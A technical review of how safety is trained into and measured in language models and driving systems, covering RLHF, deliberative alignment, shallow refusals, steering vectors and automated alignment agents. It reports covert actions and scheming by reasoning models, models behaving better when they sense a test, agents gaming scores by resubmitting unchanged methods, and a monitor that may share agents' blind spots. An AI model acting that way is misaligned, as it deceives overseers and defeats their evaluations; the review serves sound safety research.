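The rewritten versions kept the facts but explained the harm, for instance by turning a caption about a lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child. Finally, the team inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, a search procedure discards the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered the success rate to about 8%.

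The average in the last column does not show that mathematics scores fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, although models this small can hardly do the problems anyway. The effect on needless refusals is unclear, because the paper's introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, while its section on 300 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests reports no such loss.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for the two results. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits both studies and would explain why labelling worked better than filtering for offensive language. It also implies that, before choosing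 a method, a developer should decide whether the hazard lies in the model's knowledge or in its behavioural tendencies.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also takes an additive approach, mixing synthetic text into the pretraining data. The method uses no new loss and has no obvious need for filtering, and the paper reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

### Preference training and its penalty for drift

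After pretraining, developers usually show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

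where $x$ is the request and $y$ the answer. The second term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that is free to write anything will find strange text that scores highly for no good reason.

In the optimal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain harmful request 40% of the time and otherwise complies, and that a refusal scores 1 and compliance 0. After training, it would refuse 52% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 83% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty therefore preserves the starting model's bad behavior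 as well as its good behavior. No finite reward reduces the probability of compliance to exactly zero, so an attacker can still search for ways to obtain a compliant answer.

Using a single score also means deciding how much helpfulness makes up for how much harm. A detailed answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful, and annotators will weigh the two differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the two qualities separately, then trained one network for reward and another for cost. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a safe one. They trained the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit, using the same kind of adjustable multiplier as for constrained robots.

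After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the team's test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The drop is impressive, though a model that starts at 53% has a lot of room for easy improvement. The helpfulness ratings also don't separately measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

As with the robots, a limit on average cost allows rare disasters. Here, the negative costs of safe answers can offset the high cost of a disastrous one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the mean is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Adjusting the multiplier during training can also be unstable. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) mentions a later method that avoids this instability by calculating the best multiplier directly.

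### Training on written rules

Preference training leaves the model to infer the rules from thousands of comparisons. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and have it think the case through and answer.
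2. Let a second model, which also has the rules, grade the results, and keep the good ones.
3. Delete the rules from the request and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the grader's score as the reward.

The last step hides the model's reasoning from the grader, because rewarding reasoning that looks good might teach the model to disguise it. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to trick into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. The method still requires extra computation, since the model has to reason before it answers.

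In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried deliberative alignment on a harder problem, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured a broader category, covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models on a short set of principles that forbade covert actions and required the model to raise conflicts openly. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

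Schoen and colleagues doubt that these figures fully reflect the models' behaviour. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, while a lack of it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising a test and behaving well because of it, a problem with no equivalent in testing a car's perception network. If so, the rate in ordinary use would be above 0.4%, by an unknown amount.

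### Refusals that last beyond the first words

Maini and colleagues' models all appeared safe, but some stopped refusing harmful requests after a little training on mathematics. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. If the answer opens with an apology, even a model without safety training would continue it as a refusal.

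A rough calculation shows why ordinary training stops at a response's opening words. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and would go on to give a harmful answer 95% of the time after any other opening. Its overall rate of harmful answers is $0.001 \times 0.95$, or just under 0.1%. Lowering the 95% to zero would reduce the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the objective provides almost no pressure to do it. But anyone who can get the model to begin with something other than a refusal would still get a harmful answer 95% of the time.

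Qi and colleagues tested two changes. One adds training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, so that the model learns to recover at any point. This made several kinds of attack much less successful, with a small drop in a standard score for general usefulness. The other is an objective for later fine-tuning that limits changes to the probabilities of the first tokens, where the model's existing refusal behavior is concentrated, but lets the rest of the answer change freely. This objective is useful mainly when the developer controls the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the model can use a different one.

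### Correcting a steering vector

Some developers change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They take pairs of prompts, one that brings out a trait and one that does not, and average the difference in the network's internal activity. They then add this average, called a steering vector, to that activity while the model runs. The vector may also weaken refusals, even when the trait is unrelated to them.

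Li and Kasneci train a correction for the vector and leave the model alone. They look for a direction $\hat r$ (a list of numbers with length 1) and subtract the part of the vector $v$ that points along it:

$$v^* = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r$$

The training objective keeps the probability of refusing harmful requests at least as high as in the unsteered model. It has two constraints, each with its own multiplier. The corrected steering vector must have nearly the same effect on the intended trait as the original, and it must not make refusals of harmless requests more likely.

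The test covered three traits (power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction) and seven ways of making harmful requests. The average success rates of those requests were:

| | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known "refusal direction" removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
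| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had left out of training. On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly over 100% on the other models. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vector.

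Li and Kasneci also removed the constraints one at a time, which few of the other studies do. For one trait on the Llama model, the full method left false refusals 1.8 points below the unsteered level. They rose to 13.2 points above that level without the constraint on false refusals, and to 50.4 points above it without either constraint. Harmful requests succeeded least often in the version with neither constraint, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have picked the version with the most false refusals.

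### Automated researchers

People developed all these methods by trying ideas and measuring the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that job to AI agents. The work, done largely at Anthropic, covered ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and concealing uncertainty.

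For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods for a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, so most methods trained the small model on selected examples of its own output.

Chen and colleagues designed the agents' objective to prevent solutions that improved some benchmarks and neglected others. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.80 and 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.20, and a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the rest. When the agents optimised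 a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

With three to five benchmarks per failure, the leading method scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents for all ten failures. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark also reduced the failures in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

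The agents' methods also outscored those of 28 human safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, since each person had up to eight hours to write down one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. That figure is inflated because it is the highest of many noisy scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

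That check rejected a method if its score for general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell below the original model's by more than statistical noise could explain. A small real loss in these skills could still pass, as could damage to any other skill. The check also had no dedicated test for needless refusals.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that increased refusals of harmless requests or the model's awareness of being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already had some safety-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same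 kind of test that produced the 65% score.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and might share the agents' blind spots.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could fail even without cheating. Much safety research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. They did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement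 learning on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through.

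## Whether lower loss makes driving systems safer

Driving offers the most direct tests of whether lower loss leads to less harm. Researchers can compare a model's open-loop score on recorded drives with how well the same model drives in a closed-loop simulation. If low error on recordings reliably meant few crashes, developers could choose between models without simulating long hours of traffic or putting an unproven car on the road.

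Most of these studies report a correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 when one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 when it doesn't help at all. A correlation of 0.39 means that differences in one score account for about 15% of the variation in the other. Lower error should go with better driving, so the coefficient should be negative, but most of the papers omit the minus sign.

### Forty-five steering networks

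Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in depth, loss function, regularisation, and the amount and type of training data. The networks controlled only the steering, while a program with complete map and traffic information worked the throttle and brake. Each test consisted of 25 trips, and the main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data.

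The team tested each network at several stages of training and kept the half of the results with the lowest open-loop error. It then compared several ways of measuring that error:

| Error on recordings | Correlation with share of trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, front camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, front and side cameras | 0.77 |
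| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice between left, straight and right, front camera | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the correct angle, front camera | 0.64 |

Squared error was also the training loss for most of the networks, so the first row is the closest test of whether a lower loss means better driving. The link is weak, though it would probably look stronger if the worst networks were included. But developers usually choose between models that all have fairly low errors.

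Two of the networks had similar average errors on recorded driving, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The crashes usually happened because the network turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such a turn lasts only a moment, so it hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have found the best driver by choosing the network with the lowest open-loop error. For each of six design choices, they compared two to four versions of a network in each of two towns. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12 comparisons, and picking at random would have found the best driver in 4 or 5. The version that did best on the measure in the last row of the table was the best driver in 10.

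Even the closed-loop scores were not closely correlated with each other. The correlation was only 0.44 between the average share of the route that a network covered and the distance it drove between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. A network that covers much of its route can therefore still drive dangerously.

### How small errors compound

In closed-loop driving, each error carries over into the next decision, and errors compound if being off course makes the next one larger.

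Suppose three models each make ten decisions per second, and every decision moves the car 1 cm too far left. On recordings, all three have the same 1 cm error. They differ only once the car is off course. The first model keeps adding 1 cm per decision. The second is less reliable in unfamiliar positions, so it adds 1 cm plus 5% of the car's current distance from the correct path. The third adds 1 cm but also steers back by 5% of that distance.

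| Distance off course | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Error that grows off course | 13 cm | 33 cm | 209 cm |
| Error with correction | 8 cm | 13 cm | 18 cm |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 cm to spare on each side. The second model crosses the lane marking after about 3.4 seconds, while the third never gets more than 20 cm off course. The two models get the same results on any test that uses only recordings from the middle of the lane.

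The direction of the errors matters too. If a model's 1 cm errors went left or right at random, they would mostly cancel out and leave the car about 7 cm off course after five seconds, even without correction. The squared error would be the same if they all went to one side and the car drifted steadily.

This explains why the side cameras raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77. They faced 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car that had turned off course, and the test measured whether the network would steer back. Summing errors over several consecutive frames did not improve on plain absolute error, presumably because those frames still came from the expert's path.

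### Later negative results

The problem persisted in later path-planning models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between closed-loop driving quality and the usual open-loop metrics, which measure the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's. In the 2023 nuPlan Challenge, a driving competition, the method that ranked first in the open-loop test performed poorly when it had to drive.

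Wang and colleagues also describe a simple network that matched the best open-loop results on the nuScenes recordings using only the car's own speed and acceleration. In most recorded driving, the car keeps moving much as it was, so a model can predict the next few seconds well while ignoring the road and any pedestrians.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the CARLA experiment under harder conditions. They tested 82 variants of one driving model on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The variants differed in image-processing network, inputs and length of training. To get a wider range of driving ability, the team also varied the share of units randomly switched off during testing. Here the networks controlled speed as well as steering.

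The main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The two measures with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 in the earlier study now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56. The earlier study used completed trips instead of the driving score, so this isn't a strict replication.

Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors on frames where the model is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. This raised the correlation to 0.69, 0.08 above the best earlier measure. Estimating uncertainty with several separate networks raised it to 0.80. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the team optimised weights in the method and the paper does not describe a separate set of models for checking them.

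Smaller networks were also tested on physical vehicles, including a large radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. Uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with completed routes there, but unweighted error correlated better with the driving score.

### Waymo's scaling study

The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning A Technical Report* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). A team at Waymo used about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models of one design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. The seven computing budgets spanned a factor of more than 100. Each model used the previous 5 seconds to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11. Training minimised cross-entropy over a fixed list of small movements, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

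The loss and the distance between predicted and actual paths both fell steadily as computation increased. Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly trained the models to follow a route and tested them in 30-second driving simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while the rest reacted to the car.

A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Without the lower limit on progress, a model could have avoided failures by driving too cautiously. The team also adjusted each model so that excessive and insufficient progress were roughly balanced across the series.

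The number of failures fell roughly as a power law in training computation $C$, plus a constant:

$$\text{failures} = a\,C^{\,b} + K$$

Here $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much computation went into training. For example, suppose a model has 120 failures, $K$ is 20 and $b$ is −0.1. Ten times the computation would reduce the failures to about 99, and a hundred times to about 83. Under such a law, more computation keeps reducing failures, but each improvement takes far more of it than the last.

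These results support using loss to guide development, with two reservations. The failure count combines collisions with unusual progress, so it could fall even if the number of collisions stayed the same. The team also cautions that it tested too narrow a range of computing budgets to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted collisions separately in a smaller study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained driving policies on increasing numbers of recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Collisions with other vehicles became less frequent as the data grew, both for policies that imitated human drivers and for those trained by reinforcement learning. For imitation, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement-learning policies had much lower collision rates, although they trained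 on at most 10,000 scenes. The two kinds of policy also differed in their inputs and design, but the gap suggests that the choice of objective can matter more than extra data.

### How both findings can hold

Loss may track failures within one family of models and still fail to rank different designs. An invented example with two designs, each in a small and a large version, shows how:

| | Loss | Failures |
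|---|---|---|
| Design A, small | 1.0 | 30 |
| Design A, large | 0.8 | 20 |
| Design B, small | 0.9 | 50 |
| Design B, large | 0.7 | 35 |

Making design A or design B larger lowers both its loss and how often it fails. But a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss gets the large version of B, which fails more often than either version of A.

Baniodeh and colleagues give a similar explanation for the earlier negative results, which came from studies that often compared models with different architectures, sizes and objectives. Their own study at Waymo changed only the scale of training. Wang and colleagues credit them with showing that the relationship does not hold across architectures, but the Waymo study tested only one.

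The explanation is also incomplete, because the 45 steering networks were closely related and the 82 later models were variants of a single design. How a developer lowers the loss may matter more than whether the models belong to one family. Training a larger network on more data probably reduces most kinds of error, including errors in recovering from a bad position. Changing the loss function or camera setup can reduce errors on ordinary frames without improving recovery, and may even make recovery worse.

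A trend is easier to see over a hundredfold range of computation than among models of similar quality. The Waymo result therefore gives good reason to expect a much larger model with more data to drive better, but little reason to prefer one of two similar models because its loss is 1% lower.

### Open-loop scores that include safety

Newer open-loop tests check whether a planned path would be safe, instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. One of them, NAVSIM, follows each planned path for four seconds through recorded traffic and combines five ratings:

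$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,(\text{time to collision}) + 5\,(\text{progress}) + 2\,(\text{comfort})}{12}$$

Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for models that researchers had tested both on recordings and in Bench2Drive, the closed-loop simulation with 220 dangerous routes. They calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models:

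| Open-loop measure | Models | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM composite | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road alone | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision alone | 8 | 0.59 |
| No collision alone | 8 | 0.45 |

The value in the first row is negative, as expected, since a smaller path error should mean better driving. But the paper's own data give about −0.14 instead, or about +0.37 without the one model that has by far the largest path error and the lowest driving score. At any of these values, path error is of little use for ranking these models.

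With only eight models, both correlations are very uncertain. The composite's observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.55 to 0.98, and the collision rating's 0.45 with one from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. Leaving out one model, SafeDrive, raises the collision rating's correlation to about 0.67. Repeated runs of the same model can also differ by about 5 points in driving score, enough to swap some neighbouring models in the ranking.

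The first row is also not closely comparable with the others, because it covers a mostly different group of models and uses an older version of the driving score that deducts points for driving slowly.

The driving score only partly measures safety, because it also rewards progress. Hitting another vehicle multiplies a route's score by 0.6, and hitting a pedestrian by 0.5. A car that completes the route but hits another vehicle therefore scores 60, which is more than the 50 given to a car that hits nothing but gets stuck halfway. This helps explain why progress predicts the driving score better than avoiding collisions does. Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.90 when they dropped the collision rating and multiplied progress by the rating for staying on the road.

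The collision ratings of the eight models were also close together, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100. This range means the worst model had roughly four times as many collisions as the best. A developer who dismissed the collision rating because it correlates weakly with the driving score could overlook this large difference in harm.

SafeDrive had the best ratings for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came only fifth in driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but the version of the score they used for these eight models omits those penalties. Excessive caution may still have stopped the car from completing routes. Its four-second plans may also have been safe in recorded traffic but unsafe when other vehicles reacted.

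They also describe how slight slowness can compound over a longer drive. A car that is a little slow for four seconds loses only a few points in NAVSIM. On a full route, it might miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. That failure would be hard to predict from the car's collision rating or its distance from the human's path.

The NAVSIM composite did less well in the CARLA experiment with 82 variants of one model. Aich and colleagues found that it correlated clearly less with the driving score than their uncertainty-weighted error did (0.69). They attribute this to the composite's assumptions about how other road users behave. The 0.90 correlation may therefore partly reflect the large differences in quality among the eight published models, and the composite may not help much in choosing between versions of the same model.

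### Object detection and simulated collisions

Many cars use a separate detector to locate other road users, and its errors affect safety only through the software that plans the car's path. Liao and colleagues, whose EC-IoU loss penalises boxes that are too far away, report how well several detection scores correlated with collision rates in a closed-loop simulation:

| Detection score | Correlation with collision rate |
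|---|---|
| Mean average precision (mAP) | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.806 |
| Safety score for box positions (mAUSC) | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and the safety score (NDS-USC) | 0.925 |

The first two are standard accuracy scores. The safety score measures whether each predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box's nearest points are at least as close to the car as the object's. A box that covers 90% of the object's outline and is 5% too far away, for example, scores about 0.86. The score does not penalize a box for being slightly too near.

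The safety score alone was hardly better than NDS, and only the average of the two reached 0.925. Each probably captures errors that the other misses. NDS accounts for missed objects and false detections, while the safety score covers only objects that the detector found.

Liao and colleagues cite these correlations from an earlier study by the same group without saying how many detectors they are based on. The nine detectors benchmarked in the newer paper are a separate test. If the earlier study used ten detectors, for example, the plausible range for the correlation would be about 0.71 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and 0.36 to 0.95 for NDS, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The group also designed the score that did best, so a test by others on new detectors would be more convincing. Still, even mAP has a fairly strong correlation, so the results do not suggest that ordinary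 detection accuracy is irrelevant to safety.

### Dangerous vehicles that register too late

Closed-loop scores can also miss weaknesses in a policy, because most recorded scenes are uneventful and simple habits can be enough to score well on them. Jeon and colleagues therefore examined their driving policies' internal activity as well as their scores. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this activity which square of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

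More training data improved the probes' predictions for vehicles that would be near the car, relative to their predictions for distant, irrelevant ones. But the policies still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

The team then looked at simulations that ended in a collision. From four to two seconds before impact, the imitation policy's signal for nearby vehicles was weak and spread out. It became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last second. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in a second, which is roughly the distance it needs to stop under full braking on a dry road and leaves no time to react. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide much evidence.

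This analysis covers only crashes, so it excludes cases where an earlier signal led a policy to brake in time. Late signals may therefore help explain these crashes without being typical of the policies' driving.

Another experiment removed all the other vehicles from the simulation. Both kinds of policy then left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should be easier without traffic. The effect shrank with more training data. The policies had probably learned to use surrounding vehicles for something other than avoiding them, perhaps as a clue to where the road goes.

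Finally, Jeon and colleagues altered the internal signals for other vehicles, either to correct a wrong prediction or to simulate a vehicle about to cross the car's path. The car's own plan, which another probe read from the network's activity, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy. Better predictions might therefore lead to safer plans. But the team did not let the altered policies drive, so the experiment does not show how many collisions earlier signals would have prevented.

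## Which properties of a trained model predict its failures

Few safety-critical systems have simulators as good as those for driving, and even driving simulators leave out many situations. Developers therefore want to predict failures from things they can measure before release, such as accuracy on data similar to the training set, the shape of the loss around the trained parameters, or the contents of the training set. Most studies of these predictors measure how often models give wrong answers on images or sentences rather than how much harm the errors cause.

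### Accuracy on familiar data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They scored each model on a test set that resembled its training data and on one or more shifted test sets. For many kinds of shift, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

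Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for each pair of test sets. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
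| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied the training deliberately, so their evidence is more than a correlation among unrelated models. Networks trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the two test sets, as did networks tested after each pass through the data. Adding ordinary training data therefore improved accuracy on both test sets.

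However, accuracy can be predictable and still low. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have 87.5% after the shift, and one with 99% would have 94.8%. The second model would make a fifth as many errors as the first on familiar data, but about two fifths as many on shifted data. If the line continued that far, a model that made one error in a billion on familiar data would make one in about 74,000 on shifted data.

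### Where the line breaks

The worst exception was Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which a model decides whether a patch of breast-cancer tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

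The linear relationship also weakened when Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, with $R^2$ falling to 0.44. When the noise instead had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ was 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference for simple classifiers, but they could not predict which real distribution shifts would produce a linear relationship.

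Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to cause this negative correlation. A model can fit a wrong label only by relying on details unrelated to the true class, and those details may change in a new setting. The paper proves a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers.

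Some newer methods try to predict a model's accuracy on unlabeled, shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), for example, uses how often pairs of models give the same answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many such methods and found that they failed when the shift changed the mix of groups defined by a strong accidental cue. On the separate categories of an image dataset without such cues, the predictions of five methods had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with true accuracy. These methods therefore work worst in the situations for which Sagawa and colleagues designed group DRO.

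### Equal scores, different behaviour

As in driving, a trend across very different models may not help in choosing between similar ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as a network's starting parameters. They then stress-tested the models on deliberately different or difficult inputs.

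Fifty image networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted which networks would be most accurate under pixelation or other severe distortions.

In their medical example, D'Amour and colleagues used a model intended to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in real clinics. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds and tested each version on an ordinary test set of 3,712 images and a second set of 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one.

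The ten models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Small test sets also produce more variable results, but the team found that the difference in size was unlikely to explain the increase ($z = 2.47$, one-sided $p = 0.007$). Their plot shows the variation relative to the ordinary test set, not in AUC points, so it is hard to say how many patients it would affect.

Two of the models had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that referred patients above a fixed predicted probability could therefore refer different patients depending on which seed the developer used.

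Choosing the model with the lowest loss would not solve this problem, because the loss is almost no help in predicting how such closely matched models will differ on a new camera. A developer would need labelled images from that camera to choose a model, and a separate set to check the chosen one, since the best of ten scores on 287 images is partly luck. A model that does well on one stress test also may not do well on another. In a similar experiment with 100 fine-tuned language models, D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated.

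### Flatness, margin and sensitivity

Since equal scores can hide differences, researchers have looked for signs of reliability inside the network. One candidate is flatness. In a flat region, small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, so a small change in the data might do little damage too. The opposite of flatness is sharpness, which a common version measures as

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L(w + \delta) - L(w)$$

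Here $L$ is the average training loss, $w$ is the parameters and $\rho$ is the largest proportional change allowed in each parameter. The two-pixel pedestrian detector from the discussion of adversarial training has weights of 3 and −2 and a loss of 0.40 on its example image. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst change moves the weights to 2.7 and −2.2 and raises the loss to 0.49, so the sharpness is about 0.08. The limit is proportional to each weight because a developer can often multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output.

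With more than two labels, an example's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other:

$$\gamma(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} s_j(x)$$

If a network scores "dog" at 5, "cat" at 3 and "bear" at 1 for a picture of a dog, the margin is 2. A large margin suggests that the input could change somewhat without changing the answer.

Sensitivity is how far the scores can move when the input moves. For a standard network with $d$ layers,

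$$\|s(x+\delta) - s(x)\| \le \|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \dots \times \|W_d\| \times \|\delta\|$$

where $\|W_i\|$, the spectral norm, is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. Three layers that stretch by at most 2, 3 and 1.5 can together stretch by at most 9. As with interval bounds, the true maximum is usually much lower.

### What the large comparisons found

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested whether 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap, which is a network's error rate on new images minus its error rate on training images. The study used more than 10,000 image networks, trained to about the same low loss. The main analysis covered 2,187 combinations of seven training and design choices, including depth, width and learning rate (the step size in gradient descent). The new images came from the same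 source as the training images, so the study did not test distribution shift.

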